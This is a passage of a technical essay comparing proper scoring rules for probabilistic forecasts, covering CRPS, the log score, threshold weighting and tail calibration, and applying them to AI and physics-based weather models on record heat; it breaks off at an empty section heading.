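CRPS penalises doubling the standard deviation twice as much as halving it, whereas the log score penalises halving it two and a half times as much as doubling it. When the error is a factor of four, the log score's penalty is nearly seven times as large for the narrow forecast as for the wide one, because ordinary outcomes lie far out in the narrow forecast's tails, where its probability density is extremely low. CRPS avoids such large penalties because its penalty for a miss grows only in proportion to the distance.

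Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the CRPS result holds for any shape of distribution, as long as the forecast is a stretched or squeezed copy of the truth. The excess CRPS is the squared gap between the two cumulative curves, added up over all thresholds, so swapping the forecast and the truth leaves it unchanged. A forecast with scale 2 when the true scale is 1 therefore has the same excess CRPS as a forecast with scale 1 when the true scale is 2. That second case is the same as a forecast with scale ½ when the true scale is 1, but with every distance doubled, so its excess CRPS is twice as large.

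The log score has no such general rule. It penalises a spread that is too wide less than one that is too narrow for normal, exponential, Laplace and gamma distributions, among others. It does the opposite for the inverse gamma distribution, and it penalises both errors equally for the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. The claim that the log score favours wide forecasts is therefore reasonable for bell curves but can fail for other distributions.

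### What it costs to get the skew wrong

If the lognormal forecast above is the true distribution, the bell curve with the same mean and variance has an excess CRPS of $0.39 and an excess log score of 0.12. If the true distribution is instead a bell curve with a standard deviation of $45, a bell-curve forecast that is 1.5 times too wide has an excess CRPS of $1.26 and an excess log score of 0.13. Ignoring the skew is therefore about as bad as that error in spread under the log score, but less than a third as bad under CRPS.

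Skew also affects the penalty for aiming too high or too low. Buchweitz and colleagues show that shifting a forecast up or down by the same amount always costs the same in CRPS. In log score the costs are sure to match only if the true distribution is symmetric. Take the Gumbel distribution, a right-skewed curve that hydrologists fit to yearly flood peaks. If the forecast is the true curve shifted by δ, the excess log score is

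$$e^{\delta}-1-\delta .$$

A forecast that is one unit too high receives a penalty of 0.72, compared with 0.37 for one that is one unit too low. The density curve falls steeply on its left side, so a forecast shifted up assigns very little density to many outcomes. Buchweitz and colleagues found the same asymmetry in forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, which are usually right-skewed. The log score was better for forecasts shifted down than for those shifted up by the same amount.

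### Rankings that change with the score

The effect is large enough to change how real forecasters rank. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten leading teams from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub on their forecasts of weekly deaths in each US state from April 2020 to March 2023, once by log score and once by CRPS. The Hub's ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, came first under both scores. SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete was sixth by log score and second by CRPS, while OliverWyman-Navigator was fourth by log score and eighth by CRPS. On average, the four teams with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher by log score than by CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places higher by CRPS.

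In the M5 Uncertainty Competition, nearly 900 teams forecast nine quantiles of retail sales, and the organisers published the 50 best entries. The log score again ranked wide forecasters higher than CRPS did, and narrow ones lower. Both datasets consist of quantiles, so Buchweitz and colleagues had to fill in a curve between and beyond them before computing either score. The log score is especially sensitive to the choice of curve.

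Their test on 30 climate models, which simulated each summer's highest temperatures, is less exposed to this problem because the forecasts came from full simulations. At places where a model's spread was too wide, they made it too narrow by the same factor, and the average excess CRPS improved for all 30 models. Where the spread was too narrow, they made it too wide by the same factor, and the excess log score improved for all 30.

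Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, fine-tuned two models that predict values in data tables, using several proper scores as training targets. The choice of score affected how well the models predicted, and training on a score did not always give the best result on that score.

### Hedging when conditions shift

Asymmetric penalties can also give forecasters a reason to report something other than their best estimate. Buchweitz and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows the past distribution perfectly but suspects that its spread will change by an unknown factor, equally likely to be up or down. Suppose the standard deviation of the share price has been $20 and will now be either $10 or $40, with equal chances. A forecaster who has to submit a bell curve gets the best expected log score by reporting a standard deviation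 of $29 and the best expected CRPS by reporting $23, rather than the seemingly neutral $20.

The incentive is strong for the log score and weak for CRPS. A forecaster who reports a spread of $20 does 0.56 worse on the log score than one who knew which spread was coming, and a forecaster who reports $29 does 0.38 worse. On CRPS, the gap shrinks only from $1.37 to $1.33. The direction of the incentive also depends on the rule. For exponential distributions, Buchweitz and colleagues find that CRPS favours a wider forecast, while the *quadratic score*, a relative of the Brier score that uses the height of the forecast curve, favours a narrower one.

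They describe this as hedging a proper score, which is fair in that the forecaster departs from the distribution they learned from past data. But a forecaster who thinks the standard deviation is equally likely to be $10 or $40 believes in an even mixture of two bell curves, and that mixture has a standard deviation of $29. Proper scores still reward reporting the whole mixture. Hedging is a problem mainly when forecasters must choose from a fixed family of curves or cannot say how likely a change is. In the second case they have no exact belief to report, and the scoring rule affects how much extra width they add.

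### Questions on different scales

CRPS is measured in the units of the quantity being forecast. For a share price whose true standard deviation is $40, doubling the forecast's standard deviation raises CRPS by $3.66. For an inflation rate whose true standard deviation is 0.4 percentage points, the same relative mistake raises it by 0.0366 points. In a plain average of CRPS values, one share question therefore counts as much as a hundred inflation questions. The log score worsens by 0.318 in both cases. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which describes a widely used software package, warns that CRPS values are hard to compare when quantities differ by orders of magnitude.

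Averaging CRPS across questions with different units is an obvious mistake, but the same problem arises when questions share a unit but differ in scale. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) averages the CRPS over two normally distributed outcomes with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The average depends mostly on the wider one, so a model that predicts that one better will probably win even if it does much worse on the other. Buchweitz and colleagues give an example in which two forecasters submit identical forecasts, except that one skips the question with the larger scale. The one who skipped it wins on average CRPS. On log score they tie if the questions differ only in scale and the scores are measured as excess over the true distribution's score.

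Sometimes questions about larger quantities should count for more, as in Bolin and Wallin's example of disease cases in each county. A score that ignores scale gives a small county as much weight as a large one, so each resident of the small county counts for more. For a public health agency, CRPS on raw counts may be the better choice. This reason for weighting by size doesn't apply to an evaluation that mixes share prices, inflation rates and vehicle deliveries.

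Evaluators can correct for scale in several ways:

- **Dividing by a fixed number.** An evaluator can divide each question's CRPS by, for example, the quantity's typical past movement. The score remains proper if the divisor depends on neither the forecast nor the outcome. The M5 organisers used a scaled pinball loss. A common alternative is a *skill score*, which compares a forecaster's score with that of a reference forecast. Bolin and Wallin point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper.
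- **Using a log scale.** The evaluator takes logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS, so a forecast that is double the outcome is as bad as one that is half of it. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) does this, which also limits the influence of the extreme forecasts that models often make while an epidemic is growing exponentially. It works directly only for positive quantities.
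- **Dividing by the forecast's own spread.** Bolin and Wallin's *scaled CRPS* divides the average distance between forecast and outcome by the average distance between two draws from the forecast, and adds a penalty for width:

$$\mathrm{SCRPS}(F,y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}|X-y|}{\mathbb{E}|X-X'|}+\tfrac12\log\mathbb{E}|X-X'| .$$

The scaled CRPS is proper and can be computed from samples, like the ordinary CRPS, but it reverses the ordinary CRPS's asymmetry. For a normal distribution with any standard deviation, forecasting double the true standard deviation worsens the expected score by 0.137, while forecasting half of it worsens the score by 0.235. Changing to a log scale can also alter rankings, because it changes which errors count as large. Evaluators who correct for scale are therefore also choosing which errors to penalise more.

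### Should only the density at the outcome matter?

The log score is *local*, meaning that it depends only on the forecast's density at the actual value. Du (2020) argues for local scores in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*. He finds it hard to justify rewarding a forecast for probability it gave to things that didn't happen, and shows that CRPS can reward this in strange ways.

His example involves forecasts with two peaks, and this version uses share prices. A company is waiting for a court ruling. Forecaster M spreads half the probability evenly over final share prices from $50 to $70 and the other half evenly over $130 to $150. Forecaster N's forecast has the same shape but is $40 higher, with ranges of $90 to $110 and $170 to $190. The share ends at $100. M gave no chance to any price between $70 and $130, while N put half the probability within $10 of the outcome. M still gets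 the better CRPS, 18.3 against 20.8. The log score favours N, whose score is 3.7 while M's is infinite.

A forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome is at its median, and $100 is M's median even though M ruled it out. Du concludes that CRPS doesn't always give credit for probability near the outcome, which is a common argument for using it. The result is less odd if you care about thresholds. M correctly predicted that the price wouldn't pass $150, which N put at close to 50–50, while N correctly predicted that it wouldn't fall below $90, which M left uncertain. Which forecast was more useful depends on the decision. Buchweitz and colleagues note that scores derived from actual decisions are often not local.

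Du's other arguments are harder to answer. The difference between two forecasts' log scores doesn't depend on how the quantity is expressed, but their ranking under CRPS can. In his example, two forecasts of wind speed are converted to forecasts of wind power by cubing the speed. For some outcomes, CRPS ranks one forecast ahead on speed and the other ahead on power, although the conversion doesn't change the information in either forecast. The difference in log score also determines how many times more density one forecaster gave the outcome than the other, which a difference in CRPS doesn't.

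On numerical questions about AI, Metaculus compared its community prediction, which combines users' forecasts, with the Metaculus Prediction, which an algorithm made more extreme. Their CRPS was fairly close, at 0.096 for the community and 0.103 for the algorithm, but the community had a clearly better log score (0.969 against 0.842, where higher is better). A Metaculus staff member explained that the community forecasts had been overconfident and the algorithm made this worse. When a forecast has already missed badly, more overconfidence hardly changes its CRPS but can greatly worsen its log score.

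In the same discussion, a user leaned towards CRPS because it uses more of the forecast. The staff member answered that local scores have the more appealing theory but probably add noise in practice. For smooth curves the extra noise can be negligible. In the earlier example, where two forecasters give standard deviations of $40 and $50 and $40 is right, the better one needs roughly a hundred questions to have a 95% chance of leading under either score. Noise matters more when a forecaster draws a bumpy curve, or when software estimates the density from a few samples, because a small bump at the outcome affects the log score but barely changes the CRPS.

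People also disagree about whether a forecast should receive an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to what happened. Defenders say the penalty makes forecasters consider every possibility, while critics say it leads them to add arbitrary small probabilities to be safe. Bracher and colleagues think the right severity depends on the application. The leniency of CRPS is a serious flaw if an event the forecaster called impossible could ruin whoever relied on the forecast. But if the zero came from a rounding error in one of a thousand forecasts, an infinite penalty makes the average score useless.

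The choice of scoring rule often depends on the form of the forecasts. Quantiles and small sets of samples don't provide a density, so CRPS or pinball loss is the practical option, corrected for scale when the questions differ in size. When forecasters submit full curves, as they do on Metaculus, the log score is the stronger candidate for main score, because it treats questions of different sizes alike and penalises overconfidence more than CRPS does for most common distribution shapes. Du recommends always including it, and Pic and colleagues advise using several scores. If CRPS ranks A first and the log score ranks B first, an evaluator should suspect that A's forecasts are too narrow or B's too wide, and PIT histograms can show which.

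## Can the tails of a forecast be scored at all?

The investor from the first section, who cannot pay if the share passes $150, cares mainly about the upper tail. Evaluators can score that tail up to any threshold that prices sometimes pass, but the most obvious method rewards bad forecasters. Beyond the range of the data, no proper score can reliably distinguish between forecasters.

### The forecaster's dilemma

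If people check forecasts only after an extreme event, such as the share passing $150, the best strategy is to predict an extreme event every time. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes this trap and gives examples of how people often judge forecasters after a disaster. Economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis became famous. In 2012 an Italian court found six scientists and an official guilty of manslaughter after an earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people, although the supreme court later acquitted the scientists.

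They demonstrate it with a simulation like the one in the second section, where each outcome is a number μ plus random noise. The perfect forecaster corresponds to the ideal forecaster in that section, and the unconditional forecaster to the climatological one. The extremist knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
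|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist scores by far the worst, but on the largest 5% it beats the perfect forecaster. The log score gives the same reversal, which happens only when outcomes are hard to predict. If μ accounts for most of the variation, the perfect forecaster also scores best on extreme outcomes.

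The reversal also occurs with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model with the best CRPS had parameters and volatility that could change over time. On the weakest tenth or so of quarters for growth, it scored worse than a simpler model with constant volatility. On the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is implausible.

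### Why a weight on the outcome fails

Scoring only the cases above $150 amounts to multiplying each score by a weight w(y), which is 1 if the price is $150 or more and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome has density g, and let c be the average weight under that belief. The expected score is then

$$\int w(y)\,g(y)\,S(F,y)\,dy \;=\; c\int S(F,y)\,\frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{c}\,dy .$$

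The right-hand side is c times the expected score for someone who believes the density wg/c. Since S is proper, the best report is wg/c instead of g. Any weight that varies with the outcome therefore gives forecasters a reason to misreport. B thinks the share has an 11% chance of ending above $150, but B's best report under this rule puts all the probability above $150, with a mean of $169.

Selecting cases by the forecasts doesn't solve the problem either. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency testing whether an expensive system predicts heavy rain better than a cheap one. The expensive system's operators see the cheap system's forecast first. If the agency scores only the hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm, the operators can add favourable cases to the test by forecasting exactly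 20 mm whenever they think that is a better guess than the cheap system's number. If the agency scores only the hours when the cheap system forecast at least 20 mm, the operators can no longer choose the cases, but the cheap system's developers can avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

### Weighting thresholds instead

The solution is to put the weight on the thresholds, as Matheson and Winkler's construction allows. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* is

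$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(x)\,\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx .$$

The evaluator fixes the weights w(x) before the outcome is known, and every question receives a score whether or not anything extreme happened. The Brier score at each threshold is proper, so a sum of Brier scores with fixed non-negative weights is also proper. In the simulation above, with weight only on thresholds from 1.64 up, the perfect forecaster ranks first again and the extremist is far behind.

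For the investor, the weight is 1 for thresholds of $150 and above and 0 below. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), a paper on a software package, gives an equivalent method, which is to replace every price below $150 with $150, in both the forecast and the outcome, and compute the ordinary CRPS. The score is then the same whether the share ends at $40 or $140.

If the share ends at $100, A scores $0 and B scores $0.12, a small penalty for allowing for a high price. If it ends at $200, A scores $50.0 and B scores $46.2. Whichever forecaster is right leads by an expected $0.12 per question.

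Taggart points out that the thresholds below $150 also give a proper score, and that the two parts add up to the ordinary CRPS, so an evaluator can publish both. At a price of $200, A's CRPS of 94.4 is 44.4 from the lower thresholds plus 50.0 from the upper ones, and B's 77.6 is 31.4 plus 46.2. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues recommend that the users of the forecasts, rather than the forecasters, choose the weights.

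Statisticians disagree about how useful such weights are. Lerch and colleagues found that they rarely helped identify the better forecast, and that very high thresholds did harm. If no outcome passes the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecaster put above it, so the forecaster with the lighter tail wins. Suppose B is right about the share. In about a third of ten-question tests, no price passes $150, and A wins all of those. With the threshold at $200, A wins more than half of hundred-question tests. On the ordinary CRPS, B wins more than 95% of ten-question tests.

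There is also a theoretical reason to keep all the data. Neyman and Pearson proved that the most powerful test between two candidate distributions, one of which is true, uses the ratio of the probability densities they give to all the outcomes. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference in total log score. Discarding outcomes in the centre can only weaken the test.

Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, answer that weighted scores have a different purpose, which is to compare forecasts on the region a user cares about. The investor would be happy with a forecast that is accurate above $150 and poor below it, but an ordinary score might rank that forecast last. They argue that the earlier experiments couldn't show this benefit. In some of those experiments, all the forecasts were correct outside the tail of interest, so ignoring that region gained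 nothing. I see no conflict between the two arguments.

 A weighted score answers the investor's question, but it usually needs more outcomes to give a clear result.

### What no proper score can detect

Raising the threshold further does not produce a score for the most extreme part of the tail. Brehmer and Strokorb's main theorem applies to any proper score with finite expected values. Suppose H has a heavier tail than the true distribution G, so that the ratio of the probability H gives extreme outcomes to the probability G gives them grows without limit further into the tail. Then for any positive gap in expected score, however small, some forecast has a tail as heavy as H's and an expected score within that gap of G's.

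The forecast that proves it is a mixture, which puts a small share λ on H and the rest on G:

$$F_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,G+\lambda H .$$

Suppose B's bell curve is the true distribution G, and H gives a price above x a chance of (100/x)² for every x over 100, which is 25% for $200 and 1% for $1,000. A mixture with weight λ = 0.001 on H and the rest on G gives a price above $1,000 a chance of 1 in 100,000, while the bell curve gives it less than 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. Yet the mixture's expected CRPS is only about $0.00002 worse than the bell curve's, which is $22.6. Its expected log score is at most 0.001 worse, because its density is never less than 99.9% of the bell curve's.

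The general proof takes a few lines. Write S̄(F, G) for the expected score of forecast F when outcomes come from G. If outcomes come from the mixture, the expected score is the same mixture of two expected scores. The mixture is then also the honest report, so it scores at least as well as G:

$$(1-\lambda)\bar S(F_\lambda,G)+\lambda\bar S(F_\lambda,H)\;\le\;(1-\lambda)\bar S(G,G)+\lambda\bar S(G,H).$$

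When outcomes come from H, no forecast beats H itself, so S̄(F<sub>λ</sub>, H) is at least S̄(H, H). Substituting this and dividing by 1 − λ gives

$$\bar S(F_\lambda,G)-\bar S(G,G)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\bigl[\bar S(G,H)-\bar S(H,H)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term does not depend on λ, so the gap goes to zero as λ does. The proof uses only propriety, so it also applies to the threshold-weighted CRPS.

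The reverse mistake, reporting the plain bell curve when the mixture is true, is more dangerous for the investor. The difference in expected CRPS is again about $0.00002. The bell curve's expected log score is infinite, because the score penalizes it so heavily for prices far out in the tail. But the share price passes $300 only about once in 9,000 questions, and until something like that happens, the average log score gives almost no warning.

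Asking forecasters how heavy the tail is also fails. For tails like H's, where the chance of exceeding x falls as a power of x, statisticians summarise the heaviness with a *tail index*, which is larger for heavier tails. A mixture of two such distributions has the larger of their two indices, however small the heavier one's share. If a score rewarded the true index, reporting the larger index would have to earn a better expected score than reporting the smaller one for every positive share. Expected scores change smoothly with the share, so the larger index would have to do at least as well when the share is zero. But at zero the smaller index is the true one, so it should score strictly better. The variance can be scored if the forecaster reports two numbers, but Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite set of reported numbers is enough to score the tail index.

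Using several scores at once doesn't help. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that if a collection of proper scores always separates the truth from heavier-tailed forecasts by some minimum gap, it would have to impose unlimited penalties in the reverse case, when the true tail is heavier than the forecast's. The collection could then be used to detect that a tail was wrong, but not to rank two forecasters who both had it wrong.

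### What remains possible

The theorem concerns the limit as thresholds rise indefinitely, and the tail beyond a fixed threshold can still be scored. Holzmann and Klar prove that if the CRPS counts only thresholds at or above a chosen value, a forecast gets the best expected score only if it matches the true distribution throughout that region. Brehmer and Strokorb add that people who estimate a tail index usually do so to estimate something less extreme, such as a high quantile, which does have a proper score.

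Ólafsdóttir and colleagues argue that the theorem is not an objection to scoring extremes in particular, because mixing in a tiny share of another distribution can hide a forecast's variance in the same way. No method can detect a heavy-tailed share that has not affected the observed outcomes. The only way around this is to assume something about how the far tail relates to the range the data cover.

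*Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026) assumes that the tail follows a power law. The method takes, say, the 50 largest outcomes and divides each by the 51st largest. These ratios approximately follow a distribution that depends only on the tail index, so a proper score applied to them can rank forecasts of the index. The threshold, here the 51st largest outcome, must rise as the sample grows, because a fixed one may not reach the region where the power law holds. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger used the method to rank five models of US car-injury claims. The ranking changed when they split the claims by one characteristic of the policyholders, which suggests that the groups had different tails. The theory requires many outcomes from a single distribution, which a set of forecasting questions about share prices, inflation and vehicle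 deliveries does not provide.

### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail for calibration instead of scoring it. *Tail calibration* concerns both how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t and by how much.

The *occurrence ratio* covers how often:

$$\frac{\text{number of outcomes above } t}{\text{sum of the forecast chances of passing } t}.$$

If B gives a 10.6% chance of a price above $150 on each of 200 questions, B's forecasts imply about 21 such prices. If 42 occur, the ratio of observed to expected prices is about 2, and B's probabilities were about half as large as they should have been.

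The *severity* of the excesses covers how far. For each outcome y above t, the evaluator computes its position within the part of the forecast that lies above t:

$$z=\frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)} .$$

The value z is the PIT restricted to the tail above t. If the share ends at $170 and t is $150, z is 0.62 for B and 0.999996 for A, who thought a price even slightly above $150 was very unlikely. If the forecasts have the right severity, the values of z spread evenly between 0 and 1.

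A forecast is tail calibrated if the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the values of z become evenly spread as the threshold t rises towards the largest possible outcome. In practice, the evaluator tries several thresholds that are high enough to represent the tail but still leave some data above them.

A forecaster can pass either part and fail the other. One who gives exactly half the true probability of exceeding each high threshold has perfect severity but an occurrence ratio of 2. Allen and colleagues describe a *misinformed forecaster* who passes on occurrence but fails on severity. In each round, the outcome comes from an exponential distribution whose average varies from round to round. The forecaster also reports an exponential distribution, but its average is an independent draw from the same distribution of averages. This is like forecasting each day's rain in one town from the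 weather map of another town with the same climate.

Over many rounds, the forecaster's probabilities that the outcome will pass any given threshold average out to the actual frequency, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But very large outcomes mostly come from rounds with a large true average, and the forecaster doesn't know which rounds those are. In one version of the example, about 1 outcome in 256 passes a threshold of 12. Those outcomes exceed it by 5.3 on average, whereas the forecasts imply an average excess of 1.3. Only about 19% of the z values fall below one half, instead of the expected 50%, and that share falls to zero as the threshold rises.

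Ordinary calibration does not guarantee tail calibration either. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a forecaster tosses a coin to choose between reporting a uniform distribution from −1 to 1 and one from 0 to 2. The PIT histogram is flat, yet the forecasts imply three times as many outcomes above 0.9 as occur.

A forecaster who always gives the long-run distribution also passes this test, so passing does not make a forecast useful. Tail calibration therefore works best alongside a proper score. In rain forecasts that Allen and colleagues examined, two methods had average CRPS within about 1% of each other, but only one had reliable tails. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applies both checks to AI weather models. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*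 (2025) suggests adding a measure of tail miscalibration to the score used in training.

### How many questions it takes

Scoring at a fixed threshold is possible in principle, but Landsgesell and colleagues caution that rare events can require large samples. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%. On each question, the first forecaster's lead is the second one's penalty minus their own:

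| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Lead if the event does not happen | −0.000099 | −0.0090 |
| Lead if the event happens | 0.0179 | 2.30 |
| Average lead | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| Standard deviation of the lead | 0.00179 | 0.230 |
| Independent questions needed | about 2,000 | about 1,100 |

The forecaster who says 0.1% does slightly better on 99 questions out of 100 and much worse on the other one. With the Brier score, the standard deviation of the other forecaster's lead is 22 times its average. The standard error of an average over n questions is the standard deviation divided by √n, so the expected lead equals two standard errors when √n is 44, or n is about 2,000. With the log score, n is about 1,100 because the average lead is larger relative to the variation. Even with that many questions, the observed lead will reach two standard errors only about half the time.

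If an event has a true chance of 0.1% and a rival forecaster says 0.01%, the numbers are about ten times as large, at 20,000 and 11,000. A ForecastBench round has 500 questions, and few of them are about events this rare.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a forecast of 0.1% is too low can find out sooner by counting events, as the occurrence ratio does. Among 300 questions, the chance of two or more events is 4% if the true probability is 0.1% and 80% if it is 1%. Testing severity takes more data, because only outcomes above the threshold count. With 2,000 questions and a threshold that 1% of outcomes exceed, there are about 20 outcomes for checking whether the forecasts had the right shape above the threshold.

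An evaluator who knew the true probability, for example from replaying a simulation many times, could use a much smaller sample. For real events, it is more practical to test a lower threshold. If the forecasts are calibrated, about 50 of 500 outcomes should exceed the 90th percentile and about 25 the 95th, which is enough to detect large errors at those percentiles. Judging forecasts of one-in-a-thousand outcomes would then require an assumption about the shape of the tail beyond the 95th percentile.

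## How well do machine-learning weather and time-series models handle extremes?

Weather models provide the most evidence on how machine-learning forecasters handle extremes, because weather services forecast the whole globe every day and learn the outcomes within days. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) scored heat forecasts on a grid with 351,848 land cells. A year of daily forecasts on that grid gives about 128 million outcomes for each lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), compared with 500 questions in a ForecastBench round. Neighbouring cells often share a heatwave, so the outcomes are far from independent, but they still cover much rarer events than a set of questions can. Meteorologists have also long scored probabilities, and a public archive called WeatherBench 2 holds forecasts from many models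 on common grids.

### Ensembles and their spread

A weather model usually computes one future from one starting state of the atmosphere. To get a distribution, forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting states, because small differences grow quickly. The runs form an *ensemble*, and each run is a *member*. If tomorrow's temperature in London is above 38°C in 10 of 50 members, the forecast chance of exceeding that temperature is 20%.

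Researchers usually compare new models with the 50-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose model solves the equations of atmospheric motion. Machine-learning models instead learn from decades of past weather how one state follows another, and some produce ensembles by adding randomness. Google's GenCast turns random noise step by step into a possible weather map, so different noise gives a different member. Google's WeatherNext 2 makes random changes to its neural network and is trained to minimise the CRPS of the resulting ensemble.

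The *spread-skill ratio* is the ensemble's standard deviation divided by the root mean squared error of its average. It should be 1 for a calibrated ensemble and is lower if the members are too similar. The Pacific Northwest pressure simulations in the second section had a ratio of about 0.65. A ratio of 1 does not guarantee accurate tails, because the ratio doesn't measure the distribution's shape.

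The CRPS needs a small correction when evaluators compare ensembles of different sizes. It subtracts half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. Averaging over all pairs of members includes each member paired with itself, at a distance of zero, which makes small ensembles look too narrow. The "fair" CRPS leaves those pairs out.

### Record heat in 2022

Wessel and colleagues tested temperature forecasts over land for 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. They compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, with the European Centre's ensemble. Weather services usually correct an ensemble's known errors before using it, so the comparison also included a corrected version, which turns the ensemble's mean and variance into a bell curve using coefficients fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

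A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour of the day. These thresholds were fixed before the forecasts began, so the Brier score and the threshold-weighted CRPS remained proper.

| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | Corrected European ensemble | European ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS improvement over the European ensemble, 72 hours ahead | 25% | 17% | 14% | – |
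| Brier score improvement for records, 72 hours ahead | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Records observed for each one forecast, 72 hours ahead | 0.97 | about 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Records above every member, all lead times | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

The AI models' advantage was about as large on record temperatures as on ordinary ones. It shrank with lead time, from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days. The differences from the raw European ensemble were statistically significant in all 420 combinations of model, score, threshold and lead time.

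The European ensemble's tails were too light. Records occurred 48% more often than it forecast, and its spread-skill ratio was only 0.65 to 0.7 at short lead times. After correction, it forecast too many records. Both AI models forecast records about as often as they occurred, and their forecasts of how severe record temperatures would be were also reliable. This is a little surprising for WeatherNext 2, because it was trained on the CRPS, which penalizes narrow forecasts only lightly.

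The last row of the table covers only cases where a record occurred, so it rewards forecasting too many records. The corrected ensemble did very well on it but poorly on the occurrence ratio. Still, the raw ensemble's failures were real. When London broke its temperature record on 19 July 2022, every member of the forecasts issued 36 and 12 hours earlier was too cool. The AI models, particularly WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

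### An earlier study found the opposite

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared HRES, a single high-resolution run of the European Centre's model, with three AI models: Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and FuXi, from a team in Shanghai. *Science Advances* published the study in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The study covered about 160,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records for 2020 alone, according to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*.

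Zhang and colleagues found that, on the records that occurred, HRES had smaller typical errors than the AI models at nearly all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their size, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that such models have limited ability to extrapolate to unprecedented weather.

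The comparison favoured HRES in two ways. First, it scored only the observed records, so it did not penalise false alarms, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Second, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give one number, which training on squared error pushes towards the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES gives one possible future, which can be as extreme as real weather.

Suppose temperatures at some place follow a bell curve around the seasonal average, with a standard deviation of 5°C. One model forecasts departures from that average that have the same standard deviation as the real ones and a correlation of 0.9 with them. A second model multiplies each of those forecast departures by 0.9, the factor that minimises squared error.

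| | Full-strength forecast | Damped forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, all days | 2.24°C | 2.18°C |
| Average forecast when the outcome is 15°C above normal | 13.5°C above | 12.15°C above |
| Typical error on those days | 2.65°C | 3.46°C |

The damped forecast is better overall but clearly worse on extremes, although both forecasts contain the same information. On average, it falls short by 19% of the real departure from normal, which is 2.85°C on a day 15°C above normal and 3.8°C on a day 20°C above. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Beyond the record* that errors that grow with the size of the record don't show that a model is unable to extrapolate.

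### Recalibrating before scoring

To compare how much information different models' forecasts contain, evaluators can recalibrate the forecasts first. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) does this with isotonic distributional regression. For each place and lead time, the method uses pairs of forecasts and outcomes to assign a distribution to each forecast value. A higher forecast must get a distribution at least as high, and among the distributions that satisfy this constraint, the method picks those with the best average CRPS.

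The resulting average is the *potential CRPS*, and its threshold-weighted version counts only thresholds in the tail. The method uses only the order of the forecasts, so the full-strength and damped forecasts above would get the same score. A user with a long record of past forecasts could interpret new ones in much the same way. For example, if 36°C forecasts have often preceded 40°C days, a new 36°C forecast is a warning of possible 40°C heat.

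Biegert and colleagues applied this to about 20 million forecasts from 2020 for each variable and lead time. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for all four variables (pressure, temperature, wind speed and precipitation) at every lead time. The rankings hardly changed as the threshold rose from ordinary values to records.

The scores measure potential performance because the method fits its distributions to the same outcomes it then scores. To check this on Pangu-Weather and HRES, the team fitted the distributions to 2018 and 2019 and scored them on 2020. The ranking mostly held at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but the scores fell further short of their potential at more extreme thresholds. A service that wants to forecast records would have to reach that potential using very few past examples.

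### Three scores, three rankings

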